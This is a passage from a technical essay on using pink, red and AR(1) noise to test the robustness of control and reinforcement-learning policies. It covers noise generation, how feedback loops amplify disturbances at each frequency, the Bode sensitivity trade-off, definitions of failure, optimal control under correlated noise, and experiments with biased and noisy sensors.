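The Fourier method produces a whole episode in advance. A test on hardware, or one without a fixed end, may need a new value at every step. Kasdin's solution is a filter that adds up all the white-noise draws so far, with weights that depend on their age:

$$d_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t} h_k\,\varepsilon_{t-k}, \qquad h_0 = 1, \qquad h_k = h_{k-1}\,\frac{\beta/2 + k - 1}{k}$$

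nmayorov (2019), in *Algorithm for colored noise generation*, computes these weights in a few lines of Python. If β is 0, every weight after the first is zero and the output is white noise. If β is 2, all weights equal 1, so the draws simply accumulate into a random walk. For pink noise the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, decreasing roughly as $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$. An old draw gradually loses influence but never drops out completely.

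The same noise can also be written in terms of its own past values:

$$d_t = \varepsilon_t + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{8}d_{t-2} + \tfrac{1}{16}d_{t-3} + \tfrac{5}{128}d_{t-4} + \dots$$

Each new value of pink noise is computed from a sum over all past values, whereas AR(1) noise uses only the latest one. The sum gets longer at every step, and Kasdin warns that this makes the calculation slow. Stopping after $n$ terms limits the work but makes the spectrum flat below a frequency of roughly $1/(n\Delta t)$.

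A filter that starts with no past inputs produces weak noise at first. If the white draws have a variance of 1, the pink noise has a variance of 1 at the first step, 2.3 after one second and 3.3 after 1,000 steps. The variance keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of time. If a tester scales the noise to the right variance at the end of the episode, the variance at the first step is less than a third of that value. Running the filter for 1,000 steps before the episode begins reduces the growth during the episode to about 7 percent, but the noise then usually starts with an offset left by the earlier draws.

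Another step-by-step method adds several AR(1) processes with different correlation times. Lu, Muga and colleagues (2014), in *Fast shuttling of a trapped ion in the presence of noise*, use a continuous version to model disturbances of a single charged atom as an electric trap moves it. They start from Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, the continuous-time counterpart of AR(1) noise. If such a process has correlation time $\tau$ and variance $v$, its spectrum is proportional to

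$$\frac{v\,\tau}{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}$$

Lu and colleagues then combine all correlation times between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, with weights proportional to $1/\tau$. This gives every octave of correlation times the same variance. The weight cancels the $\tau$ in the numerator, and the combined spectrum is proportional to

$$\int_{\tau_1}^{\tau_2}\frac{d\tau}{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2} = \frac{\arctan(2\pi f\tau_2)-\arctan(2\pi f\tau_1)}{2\pi f}$$

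At frequencies well inside the range from $1/(2\pi\tau_2)$ to $1/(2\pi\tau_1)$, the first arctangent is close to $\pi/2$ and the second is close to zero, so the spectrum falls as $1/f$. It is flat below this range and falls as $1/f^2$ above it.

In practice, a few processes are enough. For the 20-second episode, a tester could use five, with correlation times of 0.02, 0.08, 0.32, 1.28 and 5.12 seconds and a fifth of the variance each. Their sum is approximately pink from about 0.03 to 8 Hz, and the program has to store only five numbers. Even with correlation times a factor of ten apart, the spectrum stays within about 6 percent of the 1/f line in the middle of the range.

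Kasdin objects to this method because no finite number of AR(1) processes gives an exact 1/f spectrum, longer sequences need ever slower processes, and the chosen correlation times build particular time scales into noise that should have none. These are good reasons to avoid the method in a simulation of unlimited length, but they matter much less in a robustness test, where episodes are short and the tester has to choose a lowest frequency anyway. The method also avoids the weak start if each process starts at a value drawn from its long-run distribution.

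### Pink, red and AR(1) noise compared

Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard et al., 2023) describes as closely related to red noise, resembles red noise only over short periods. Over periods much longer than its correlation time, it behaves like white noise.

The table below compares four kinds of noise with equal variance, sampled at 50 Hz. The pink and red noise come from the Fourier method, with 1,000 steps and no zero-frequency term. The AR(1) noise has a correlation time of 0.22 seconds. Its coefficient of 0.914 makes its autocorrelation equal to that of pink noise at a lag of 0.2 seconds.

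| Noise | Power up to 1 Hz | Autocorrelation after one step | After 0.2 s | After 1 s | Standard deviation left after averaging over 1 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| AR(1) | 61% | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 59% |
| Pink | 53% | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 63% |
| Red | 97% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 95% |

AR(1) and pink noise are nearly the same by the first and last measures, but their autocorrelations differ. Pink noise changes more from one step to the next because it contains more fast variation, yet it is still noticeably correlated with its earlier values after a second, when the AR(1) noise is almost uncorrelated with its own. Averaging over five seconds reduces the standard deviation to 40 percent of its original value for pink noise and 29 percent for the AR(1) noise.

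For lags from a few steps up to about a tenth of the episode, the autocorrelation of pink noise is approximately

$$\rho(k) \approx \frac{\ln\big(N/(2\pi k)\big)}{\ln(N/2)+0.58}$$

Each doubling of the lag therefore lowers the autocorrelation by the same amount, about 0.10 in an episode of 1,000 steps. It is 0.41 after 0.2 seconds, 0.31 after 0.4 seconds and 0.20 after 0.8 seconds. Kasdin derived the same logarithmic decline for pink noise that starts from zero.

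The autocorrelation of AR(1) noise falls to $1/e$, or 37 percent, after one correlation time, however long the sequence is. The autocorrelation of pink noise takes 0.26 seconds to fall that far in a sequence of 1,000 steps and 1.1 seconds in a sequence of 10,000 steps, so a "correlation time" measured for pink noise depends mostly on the length of the recording.

Red noise depends even more on its slowest waves than pink noise does. It is a random walk, so its variance grows in proportion to time. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 times that of the first step, compared with 3.3 times for pink noise from Kasdin's filter. In the Fourier version, the wave that completes one cycle per episode carries 61 percent of the power in red noise and 15 percent in pink noise. An episode of red noise is therefore mostly one slow swing. Pink noise combines slow swings with substantial fast variation,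 since nearly half of its power lies above 1 Hz.

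## How a feedback loop amplifies slow and fast disturbances

Pink noise has more slow variation and less fast variation than white noise of the same variance. Whether that makes it more harmful depends on how strongly the closed loop responds at each frequency. Exact formulas exist for a linear loop, in which the action is proportional to the error. A smooth neural policy behaves almost linearly while the machine stays near its target, so the linear case is a reasonable guide to small errors, though not to what happens once a motor reaches its limit.

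### The gain at each frequency

Take a machine with a single error $x_t$, such as a cart's distance from a mark. At each step the controller applies a correction $u_t$ and a disturbance $d_t$ pushes the cart:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t$$

The gain $k$ is the fraction of the error that the controller tries to remove in one step. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

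$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + d_t, \qquad a = 1-k$$

The loop is stable if $k$ lies between 0 and 2. With $k = 0.1$ the controller removes only a tenth of the error per step. With $k = 1$ it removes the whole error in one step. With $k = 1.9$ it corrects by almost twice the error, so the cart ends up on the other side of the mark, nine tenths as far away.

If the disturbance is a pure wave, a stable linear loop settles into a wave of the same frequency with a different size and timing. The ratio of the two sizes is the loop's gain at that frequency, and the gains at all frequencies, together with the shifts in timing, make up its frequency response. To find it here, set $d_t = e^{i\omega t}$ and $x_t = G e^{i\omega t}$, where $\omega = 2\pi f \Delta t$ is the wave's angle per step. The loop equation becomes $G e^{i\omega} = aG + 1$, so

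$$|G(f)|^2 = \frac{1}{|e^{i\omega}-a|^2} = \frac{1}{1 - 2a\cos\omega + a^2}$$

The gain is $1/k$ for very slow waves and $1/(2-k)$ for the fastest possible wave, which changes sign at every step. At 50 steps a second, the sluggish controller has a gain of 10 for the slowest disturbances, 1 at about 8.8 Hz, and 0.53 at 25 Hz. The overreacting controller has these end values reversed, with 0.53 for the slowest disturbances and 10 at 25 Hz.

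Noise is a sum of many waves. Because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated with each other, their variances add up, and each contributes its own variance times the squared gain:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \int_0^{1/(2\Delta t)} |G(f)|^2\, S(f)\, df$$

Here $S(f)$ is the power spectral density of the disturbance. The formula holds for any stable linear loop that has settled and any noise with a spectrum that doesn't change over time. Two disturbances of equal variance can cause very different errors if only one has most of its power at frequencies where the gain is high.

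### Sluggish and overreacting controllers

Under white noise, the current error is independent of the next disturbance, so the variance satisfies $\mathrm{Var}(x) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \sigma^2$, which gives $\mathrm{Var}(x) = \sigma^2/(1-a^2)$. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) uses the matrix version of this equation, the Lyapunov equation, to calculate a linear policy's expected reward without simulation.

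Correlated noise adds a term for every lag $n$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a^n \rho(n)\Big]$$

For AR(1) noise with $\rho(n) = \varphi^n$, the sum is a geometric series, and the bracket simplifies to

$$\frac{1+a\varphi}{1-a\varphi}$$

With $\varphi = 0.9$, the sluggish controller's error variance is $1.81/0.19$, or about 9.5, times its white-noise value. For the overreacting controller, $a = -0.9$, so the ratio is $0.19/1.81$ and the error variance is about a tenth of its white-noise value.

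The error variance for pink noise has no such simple expression, but the variance rule gives it numerically. The table uses the Fourier method with 1,000 steps and no constant term. All three disturbances have variance $\sigma^2$, and the last three columns give the error variance in units of $\sigma^2$.

| $k$ | Gain, slowest waves | Gain, fastest wave | White | AR(1), $\varphi = 0.9$ | Pink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
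| 0.1 | 10 | 0.53 | 5.3 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The sluggish controller's variance is 9.5 times as high under pink noise as under white noise, while the overreacting controller's is about a fifth as high. AR(1) noise reduces the overreacting controller's variance even more because it has less power at the highest frequencies, where this controller is most sensitive.

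The reason is easiest to see by writing the error as a sum of past disturbances:

$$x_t = d_{t-1} + a\,d_{t-2} + a^2 d_{t-3} + \dots$$

If $a$ is positive, all the weights are positive, so disturbances in the same direction add up and disturbances that keep changing direction mostly cancel. If $a$ is negative, the weights alternate in sign, so a steady disturbance mostly cancels itself and one that reverses at every step builds up. When $k = 1$, the error depends only on the latest disturbance, so it has the same variance as the disturbance, whatever the colour of the noise.

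Neither noise is always the harder test. Two controllers that both have an error variance of $5.3\sigma^2$ under white noise differ in error variance by a factor of nearly fifty under pink noise. Measured by error variance alone, pink noise is likely to be harder for a sluggish policy, and white noise for a policy that makes the machine jitter around its target.

Population ecologists found the same reversal in models of extinction. In some models, a disturbed population returns smoothly to equilibrium, as the cart does when $a$ is positive. In others, it overshoots and oscillates, as the cart does when $a$ is negative. *Timescale analyses of fluctuations in coexisting populations*, a paper on squirrels, reports that in many studies slow environmental noise raised the risk of extinction in the first kind of model and fast noise raised it in the second. Some studies had different results,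 and the differences seem to depend on details of the models and on how likely catastrophic events are.

These population models are nonlinear, which can complicate the pattern. In *Confounding Environmental Colour and Distribution Shape Leads to Underestimation*, when the noise was moderate or strong, the fluctuations of a smoothly returning population first grew and then shrank as the noise became redder. They tended to keep growing only under weak noise, where a linear approximation should work best. Both 1/f and AR(1) noise produced these results. The usual ways of generating the noise also changed how often each value occurred, which confounded the effect of its colour. A comparison of policies could have the same problem if the pink noise were Gaussian and the white noise uniform.

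### Integral action

The sluggish controller handles slow disturbances badly because its correction depends only on the present error. A constant push $d$ moves the cart until the correction $kx$ balances the push, which leaves an error of $d/k$. When $k = 0.1$, the error is ten times the push.

Integral action removes this error. The controller keeps a running sum $q_t$ of past errors and adds a correction proportional to it:

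$$u_t = -k\,x_t - k_I\,q_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + x_t$$

The sum keeps changing while any error remains, so it can settle only when the error is zero and $k_I q$ cancels the push. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, explain that the controller's gain is infinite at zero frequency, so it eliminates constant disturbances and reduces slow ones. They also describe a controller that eliminates a wave of one known frequency, but it would be little use against pink noise, which is spread over many frequencies.

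Adding a weak integral term, $k_I = 0.0025$, to the sluggish controller changes its gains considerably:

| Disturbance | Without integral action | With integral action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant push (gain) | 10 | 0 |
| Wave at 0.05 Hz (gain) | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Wave at 0.4 Hz (gain) | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Wave at 1 Hz (gain) | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| White noise (error variance) | $5.26\sigma^2$ | $5.39\sigma^2$ |
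| Pink noise (error variance) | $50\sigma^2$ | $31\sigma^2$ |

Integral action reduces the error variance by 38 percent under pink noise but raises it by 2.5 percent under white noise. Someone who tuned this controller with white noise alone would see only the increase and might leave the integral term out.

A policy that acts only on the latest observation cannot keep a running sum of past errors unless the observation includes one. A policy with memory could learn to keep one, but training with white noise does little to encourage this because it leaves almost no lasting error to correct. Experienced designers sometimes omit integral action too. Åström and Murray design a controller without it for the sideways motion of a vertical-takeoff aircraft, and note that this makes the controller sensitive to slow disturbances.

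Integral action can cause overshoot when a motor reaches its limit, a problem called integrator windup. In a simulation by Åström and Murray, a car on cruise control slows down on a hill so steep that full throttle gives only slightly more torque than the car needs to overcome gravity. The speed error shrinks very slowly, and the sum of errors keeps growing. When the car regains its target speed, about 25 seconds after reaching the hill, the sum is so large that the throttle stays fully open and the car speeds well past the target. An extra feedback path that holds the sum back while the throttle is at its limit removes the overshoot. A long swing of pink noise could cause windup by holding a motor at its limit for many steps, whereas white noise of the same variance would be much less likely to.

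### Better rejection in one band costs something in another

The gains in the last table fall at 0.05 Hz but rise at 0.4 and 1 Hz. Bode's sensitivity integral, a theorem about linear feedback, makes some trade-off of this kind unavoidable, so the rise isn't a sign of poor tuning.

The theorem concerns the sensitivity function, the ratio of the error with feedback to the error that the same disturbance would cause without it. Where the ratio is below 1, feedback helps, and where it is above 1, feedback makes things worse. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, prove the discrete-time version by breaking the logarithm of the sensitivity into terms of the form $\ln|e^{i\omega}-p|$. Each term averages to zero over all frequencies if $|p| \le 1$ and to $\ln|p|$ otherwise. The closed loop is stable, so its own terms all vanish, and only unstable modes of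 the machine without its controller contribute:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \ln|\text{sensitivity}|\, d\omega = \sum_{|p_i|>1} \ln|p_i|$$

Here the $p_i$ are the factors by which the uncontrolled machine's modes grow or shrink in each step. If no mode grows, the average is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies requires an equal increase, measured in logarithms, at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

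Feedback amplifies disturbances more, on average, in machines that are unstable without it. One of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples is a magnetic levitation system with a mode that grows by a factor of 1.22 per step. The natural logarithm of its sensitivity averages 0.2 over all frequencies, so feedback increases the effect of a disturbance by 22 percent in the geometric mean. The system still needs feedback to levitate.

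Chen, in *Principles of Feedback Design*, notes that some continuous-time loops can avoid the trade-off, but that avoiding it is harder in discrete time. The discrete-time case applies to a policy that acts at fixed intervals, at least for small errors, where the policy is roughly linear.

The same identity applies directly to the cart's gain from disturbance to error. The formula for $G$ has a single term with $p = a$, so the logarithm of the gain averages zero for every stable $k$, and tuning can only move gain from one frequency to another. All the controllers in the first table, and the one with integral action, have a geometric mean gain of exactly 1.

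This explains why $k = 1$ is the best choice under white noise. White noise weights all frequencies equally, so its error variance is the ordinary average of the squared gain. That average is never smaller than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only when the gain is the same at every frequency. Under pink noise, a flat response is no longer best, because accepting a higher gain at high frequencies, where the noise has little power, allows a lower gain at low frequencies.

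The exchange is favourable because Bode's integral is taken over frequency in hertz, not in octaves. The integral term lowers the sluggish controller's gain only below about 0.27 Hz. That band is 1 percent of the range up to 25 Hz, but it contains about a third of the power of pink noise. In return, the gain rises slightly between 0.27 and 13 Hz, a band so wide that the increase is small at most frequencies.

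A well-designed loop may therefore reduce slow disturbances much more than fast ones. An exercise in Åström and Murray's book gives the sensitivity function of a loop and a disturbance that includes three waves. The two slow waves have amplitudes of 5 and 3, and the loop reduces both to about 0.5. The third wave, which is five to nine times as fast, starts at 0.5 and keeps 98 percent of its amplitude, so it ends up about as large as the other two.

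### Variance and failure

A tester usually counts failures, and error variance does not determine their number. Suppose an episode fails as soon as the error exceeds a limit $b$. In the 1940s the engineer Stephen Rice derived a formula for how often a smooth Gaussian signal with mean zero rises through a level:

$$\nu_b = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,\frac{\sigma_{v}}{\sigma_x}\; e^{-b^2/(2\sigma_x^2)}$$

The error has standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and its rate of change has standard deviation $\sigma_v$. For a given $\sigma_x$, a slower error has a smaller $\sigma_v$ and crosses the limit less often. But the fraction of time it spends beyond the limit depends only on $\sigma_x$, so it stays there longer each time, on average.

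The cart with $k = 1$ isolates this effect, because its error has the same variance under every noise. Let the limit be $3\sigma$ in either direction. The error jumps from step to step, so Rice's formula for smooth signals doesn't strictly apply, but the correlation between neighbouring steps gives the corresponding numbers:

| Disturbance | Steps beyond the limit, per 1,000 | Separate visits | Average length of a visit |
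| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 step |
| Pink | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 steps |
| AR(1), $\varphi = 0.9$ | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 steps |

If one step beyond the limit counts as a failure, 93 percent of white-noise episodes fail. Pink noise causes fewer failures because its excursions beyond the limit are longer and tend to cluster, which leaves more episodes without any. No Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same marginal variance can cause more failures than white noise under this criterion. This follows from an inequality Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967, which shows that correlation can only raise the probability that all the values stay within their limits.

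With the same controller, machine and noise, a different definition of failure reverses the ranking. Suppose the cart fails only if its error, averaged over one second, exceeds $\sigma$ in either direction. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of white noise to 14 percent of its original value, so exceeding the limit would take a seven-sigma event. It reduces the standard deviation of pink noise only to 63 percent, so the average exceeds the limit about 11 percent of the time.

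The appropriate definition of failure depends on the machine. A drone flying near a wall fails at first contact, while a motor that overheats fails only after a long overload. A walking robot may recover from a brief stumble but not from a sustained lean.

The definition of failure matters less when the loop amplifies the two noises very differently. For the sluggish controller, the standard deviation of the error, $\sigma_x$, is $2.3\sigma$ under white noise and $7.1\sigma$ under pink noise. With a limit of $10\sigma$ and failure at first contact, at most about one white-noise episode in 75 would fail. Under pink noise, the error is beyond the limit 16 percent of the time. When the limit is several standard deviations away, a difference in $\sigma_x$ changes the crossing rate far more than a difference in speed does, because $\sigma_x$ appears inside the exponential in Rice's formula.

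A third kind of failure is instability caused by changes inside the loop, such as a stronger motor or an extra delay. If a linear loop is stable, added noise of bounded variance cannot make it unstable, whatever the noise's colour, because the noise enters from outside and doesn't change the loop's own dynamics. Venkataraman and Seiler examined a controller that was optimal for its task under white noise, but would have become unstable if the motor gain had risen by only 0.07 percent. Such a controller could still score well in a test with pink or white noise. Designing for stronger process noise made the safety margin even smaller. Varying the motor gain at random during training improved the margin but somewhat reduced performance.

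### How noise colour changes the best controller

So far the controllers have been fixed. In linear-quadratic control, the problem is to find the best controller for a linear system under a given noise. The best controller is the one that minimizes a weighted sum of the squared errors and squared actions.

*Pink Noise LQR* (Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues, 2024) studies coloured noise in this setting because reinforcement learning uses it for exploration. It shows that for a given linear policy, noise colour does not affect the expected trajectory. The cart's disturbance has mean zero, so its expected error after $t$ steps is $a^t x_0$ however the disturbance is correlated over time. A tester who averaged the paths of many episodes would see no difference between pink and white noise, even if individual paths were far more spread out under one of them.

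The expected cost does depend on colour. Hollenstein and colleagues split it into the cost of the same system without noise and a noise cost that does not depend on the starting point. If the cart pays $x^2 + u^2$ at each step, its total cost over a long episode of $T$ steps is approximately

$$\frac{1+k^2}{1-a^2}\,\Big[x_0^2 + T\sigma^2 c(k)\Big]$$

where $c(k)$ is the ratio of the error variance to its white-noise value. Under white noise $c$ is always 1, so the bracket doesn't depend on $k$ and the same gain is best from every starting point. Under pink noise $c$ falls as $k$ rises, which favours a stronger response. Far from the target $x_0^2$ dominates and the best gain is close to the noise-free one. Near the target the noise term dominates and the best gain changes. Hollenstein and colleagues found the same pattern in their model.

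The change can be large. The following table gives the average cost per step for the cart near its target, in units of $\sigma^2$:

| Gain | White | Pink | AR(1), $\varphi = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62, best for white | 1.62 | 3.02 | 3.31 |
| 1.25, best for pink | 2.73 | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| 1.50, best for AR(1) | 4.33 | 2.01 | 1.64 |

The gain that is optimal for white noise gives a loss 61 percent above the minimum under pink noise, and the gain that is optimal for pink noise gives a loss 69 percent above the minimum under white noise. A policy trained with one type of noise may therefore do worse in a test with the other simply because the disturbance is unfamiliar.

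These policies look only at the present error. Shibl, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Quadratic Control with Non-Markovian and Non-Semimartingale Noise Models*, derived the best controller when it can also use the history of the noise. It has the form

$$u = -K\,(x + V)$$

The matrix $K$ is the same as for white noise, and $V$ is a prediction of how future noise will affect the system, given the noise so far. White noise can't be predicted from its past, so $V$ is zero and the controller reduces to the classical one. A policy without memory has no separate prediction term, so it can only exploit correlation in the noise by changing its gain. This is consistent with Hollenstein and colleagues' finding that the optimal policy changes.

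In the cart example, a controller can calculate the last disturbance from two successive errors and the action between them, then use it to predict the next one. Under the AR(1) noise, the best controller with this information keeps the gain of 0.62, adds a correction of $-0.85\,d_{t-1}$ and has a cost of 1.43. Retuning the gain alone already reduced the cost from 3.31 to 1.64, so most of the improvement in this example requires no memory.

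If large actions are not penalized, prediction can reduce the error much further. The controller then cancels all of the disturbance except the part it could not predict. The variance of that part is $(1-\varphi^2)\sigma^2 = 0.19\sigma^2$ for the AR(1) noise, about $0.3\sigma^2$ for pink noise from Kasdin's filter after 1,000 steps, and $\sigma^2$ for white noise. Pink noise is therefore easier to cancel than white noise for a controller designed using the statistics of the noise.

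Shibl and colleagues also tested their controller in simulation on a pendulum balanced on a cart. The classical controller's output reached the limit of 1,000 within the first second, and after about four seconds the cart's position and the pendulum's angle grew exponentially. The new controller kept both bounded. This result is weak evidence about the effect of pink noise, because the simulated noise was fractional Brownian motion with a parameter of 0.35. Its successive increments have a correlation of about −0.19, so each push tends to reverse the last one rather than add to it and cause drift.

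The runaway growth is also suspicious, since added noise cannot destabilize a stable linear loop. The limit on the controller's output or some detail of the simulation is a more likely cause. Shibl and colleagues show one trajectory for each case and include no run with white noise of equal variance, so the test does not separate the effect of the noise's correlation from that of its strength.

Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, compared three controllers on a simulated ring of 20 connected power-network nodes. The first was optimal for a nominal noise that was independent from step to step. The second guarded against the worst noise within a certain distance of the nominal one, provided it was still independent over time. The third allowed the worst-case noise to have any correlation over time. The test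 noise had the covariance

$$\hat{\Sigma} + \kappa\,\Sigma_{\text{corr}}$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the nominal covariance and $\Sigma_{\text{corr}}$ a random matrix that includes correlations between time steps. The third controller had the lowest cost when $\kappa$ was above 0.15, and cost slightly more than the others below that.

Nylöf and colleagues call $\kappa$ the correlation intensity, but increasing it also makes the noise stronger. Both matrices have ones on the diagonal, so every component has marginal variance $1 + \kappa$, which rises from 1.01 to 11 over the tested range. Comparing the costs at two values of $\kappa$ therefore can't separate the harm done by correlation from the harm done by stronger noise.

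This problem does not change the ranking of the controllers. All three are linear and the noise has mean zero, so dividing the whole covariance by $1 + \kappa$ would divide every controller's cost by the same number. Nylöf and colleagues report costs relative to the third controller, and these ratios would be the same if the variance were held constant. Protection against independent noise was therefore not enough when the noise was strongly correlated. But $\Sigma_{\text{corr}}$ also changes how the disturbances at different nodes relate to each other within a single step, which may explain part of the third controller's advantage.

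The experiment is also a poor test of slow disturbances because it covers only two control steps, and the correlations between them are as likely to be negative as positive. A disturbance at one node may persist into the second step while a disturbance at another reverses, so the third controller is better protected against correlation in general, not specifically against drift.

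## Sensor errors: why a policy can average out fast noise and still follow drift

A sensor error does not push the machine. It changes the reading, and the machine moves only because the policy responds. The cart from the last section, whose controller removes a fraction $k$ of the error at each step, now acts on the reading $x_t + d_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,(x_t + d_t) = a\,x_t - k\,d_t, \qquad a = 1-k$$

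Written as a sum of past sensor errors, the cart's position is

$$x_t = -\big(k\,d_{t-1} + k a\,d_{t-2} + k a^2 d_{t-3} + \dots\big)$$

If $k$ is between 0 and 1, all the weights are positive and add up to 1, so the position is minus a weighted average of past sensor errors. Averaging mostly cancels independent errors but leaves a constant error unchanged. If the sensor reads 10 cm too far to the right, the cart settles 10 cm too far to the left, whatever the gain.

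The table gives the standard deviation of the cart's position, in units of the sensor error's own standard deviation:

| $k$ | White noise | Pink noise | Constant offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1 |

The sluggish controller, which let slow pushes build up to ten times their size, does best against fast sensor noise because it averages over more readings. Against an offset, no gain is better than any other. Integral action doesn't help either, because it drives the reading to zero, which leaves the true position wrong by exactly the offset.

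### How much a series of readings is worth

A policy with memory can average readings before it acts. Suppose an object stays still and a sensor reports its position $n$ times with AR(1) noise. If the policy knows the noise's correlation $\varphi$ and combines the readings in the best linear way, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n(1-\varphi) + 2\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

independent readings. Fifty readings are worth 50 when $\varphi = 0$, but only 3.6 when $\varphi = 0.9$ and 1.2 when $\varphi = 0.99$. With a persistent offset they are worth one, however many there are. A plain average of 50 readings with pink noise, taken over one second as in the earlier example, is worth about 2.5.

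For this reason, some designers avoid white noise when they train policies with memory. *VLD* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, uses Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise to simulate errors in the estimated distance to a goal, because recurrent policies integrate their observations over time.

Missing readings behave similarly. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car that follows another vehicle and sometimes fails to detect it. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 percent and then levelled off. But the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap in detection was short enough.

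### When memory can find the error

Sensor noise of any colour hides the true state, but correlated noise also has a history of its own. With AR(1) noise on the sensor, the observation and the noise follow

$$o_t = s_t + z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = \varphi\,z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The pair $(s_t, z_t)$ is Markov, but the policy receives only their sum. A drone whose sensor places it 10 cm to the right of its target may be there, or it may be on target with a sensor error of 10 cm, and the two cases lead to different future readings. Earlier readings help tell them apart, so the observations are not Markov.

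Past readings help a policy less when the sensor error looks like real motion. If the drone's position reading jumps by 10 cm in a fiftieth of a second, the drone cannot have moved that fast, and a policy with memory can discount the jump. But a 10 cm change over five seconds may well be real drift, which the policy has to correct.

A policy can sometimes infer even a constant sensor error from the physics. On a cart-pole, a pole that stays balanced while the cart does not accelerate must be upright, so if the sensor keeps reporting 2 degrees, the offset is 2 degrees. This does not work for an offset in the cart's position, because the rail is the same everywhere. A cart at 10 cm with a correct sensor and a cart at zero with a 10 cm offset produce identical readings under identical actions. However much the policy remembers, it cannot distinguish them without a second sensor or a landmark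 such as the end of the rail.

Missing information can be much easier to recover than a hidden offset. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) reports an experiment with PPO policies trained on CartPole, a standard version of the cart-pole task, with both velocities removed from the observation. A policy that used only the current observation scored 43 out of 500. A policy that also received the two previous observations scored 500 in every run, because the change between two accurate positions gives the velocity. The experiment had no sensor noise, so it shows that memory can restore a missing quantity but doesn't show that memory can remove drift.

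### Equal spread, different duration

Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023), in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, come closest to a fair comparison of fast and lasting sensor errors. In their simulation, a robot pushes a box across a table to a target position and angle. The policy has an LSTM, a network layer that carries a memory from step to step, and acts 30 times a second. They froze one policy and added Gaussian errors to the measured positions of the box and the pusher, and to the angle of the box. They drew the errors either afresh at every step or once per episode. Each success rate comes from 1,000 episodes with a limit of 30 seconds:

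| Standard deviation | New error every step | One error per episode | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 cm, 0.02 rad | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.30 cm, 0.06 rad | 99.4% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| 0.45 cm, 0.09 rad | 99.0% | 84.5% | 90.6% |

The errors in the first two columns of results have the same marginal variance in each row. At the largest size, the policy fails in 1.0 percent of episodes with white noise and 15.5 percent with a constant error. It also takes longer to reach the target with the constant error, averaging 9.1 seconds instead of 5.4. With 1,000 episodes each, chance cannot explain the difference in failure rate. Unfamiliarity is also unlikely to explain it, since the policy had trained with both kinds of error at the smallest size in the table.

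A simple calculation suggests that the policy mostly followed its readings. An episode succeeds if the box comes to rest within 0.75 cm and 0.17 radians of the target. If the policy always placed the box exactly where the faulty readings indicated, it would succeed in 95 percent of episodes at the middle error size and 71 percent at the largest. The measured success rates are 95.7 and 84.5 percent. The gap at the largest size may arise because an episode continues until the box is within the limits or time runs out, so the policy can keep nudging the box and sometimes reach the target by accident.

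This is strong evidence about persistent offsets, but only for one task and one policy. Pink noise lies between the two conditions, and the experiment did not measure its failure rate. The last column suggests that pink noise could be milder than an offset, since adding fast errors to the largest constant ones raised the success rate from 84.5 to 90.6 percent, even though this doubled the total variance.

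### Noise that rescues a biased drone

Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, found the same effect in a more extreme form. They trained three PPO policies to fly a small drone past obstacles to a target, one without position noise, one with white position noise of 0.1 metres and one with white position noise of 1 metre. They froze the policies and tested each setting in 1,000 simulated episodes.

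The policy trained with 0.1 metres of noise reached the target in about 72 percent of episodes without test noise and in 56 percent under the largest white noise, which had a standard deviation of 3 metres. With a filter that smoothed the position estimate, its success rate stayed near 70 percent at every level of white noise. A constant error was far more harmful. An error of 0.12 metres on each axis, one twenty-fifth of the largest white noise's standard deviation, reduced success to about 35 percent. The policy trained without noise failed completely at a constant error of about 0.16 metres. Filters didn't help against the constant error, as the averaging argument predicts.

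Adding noise to the constant error helped a great deal, however. At 0.12 metres of bias, white noise of 0.1 metres raised success from 35 to over 70 percent. Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real Crazyflie drone and a bias of 0.15 metres, with five flights per setting:

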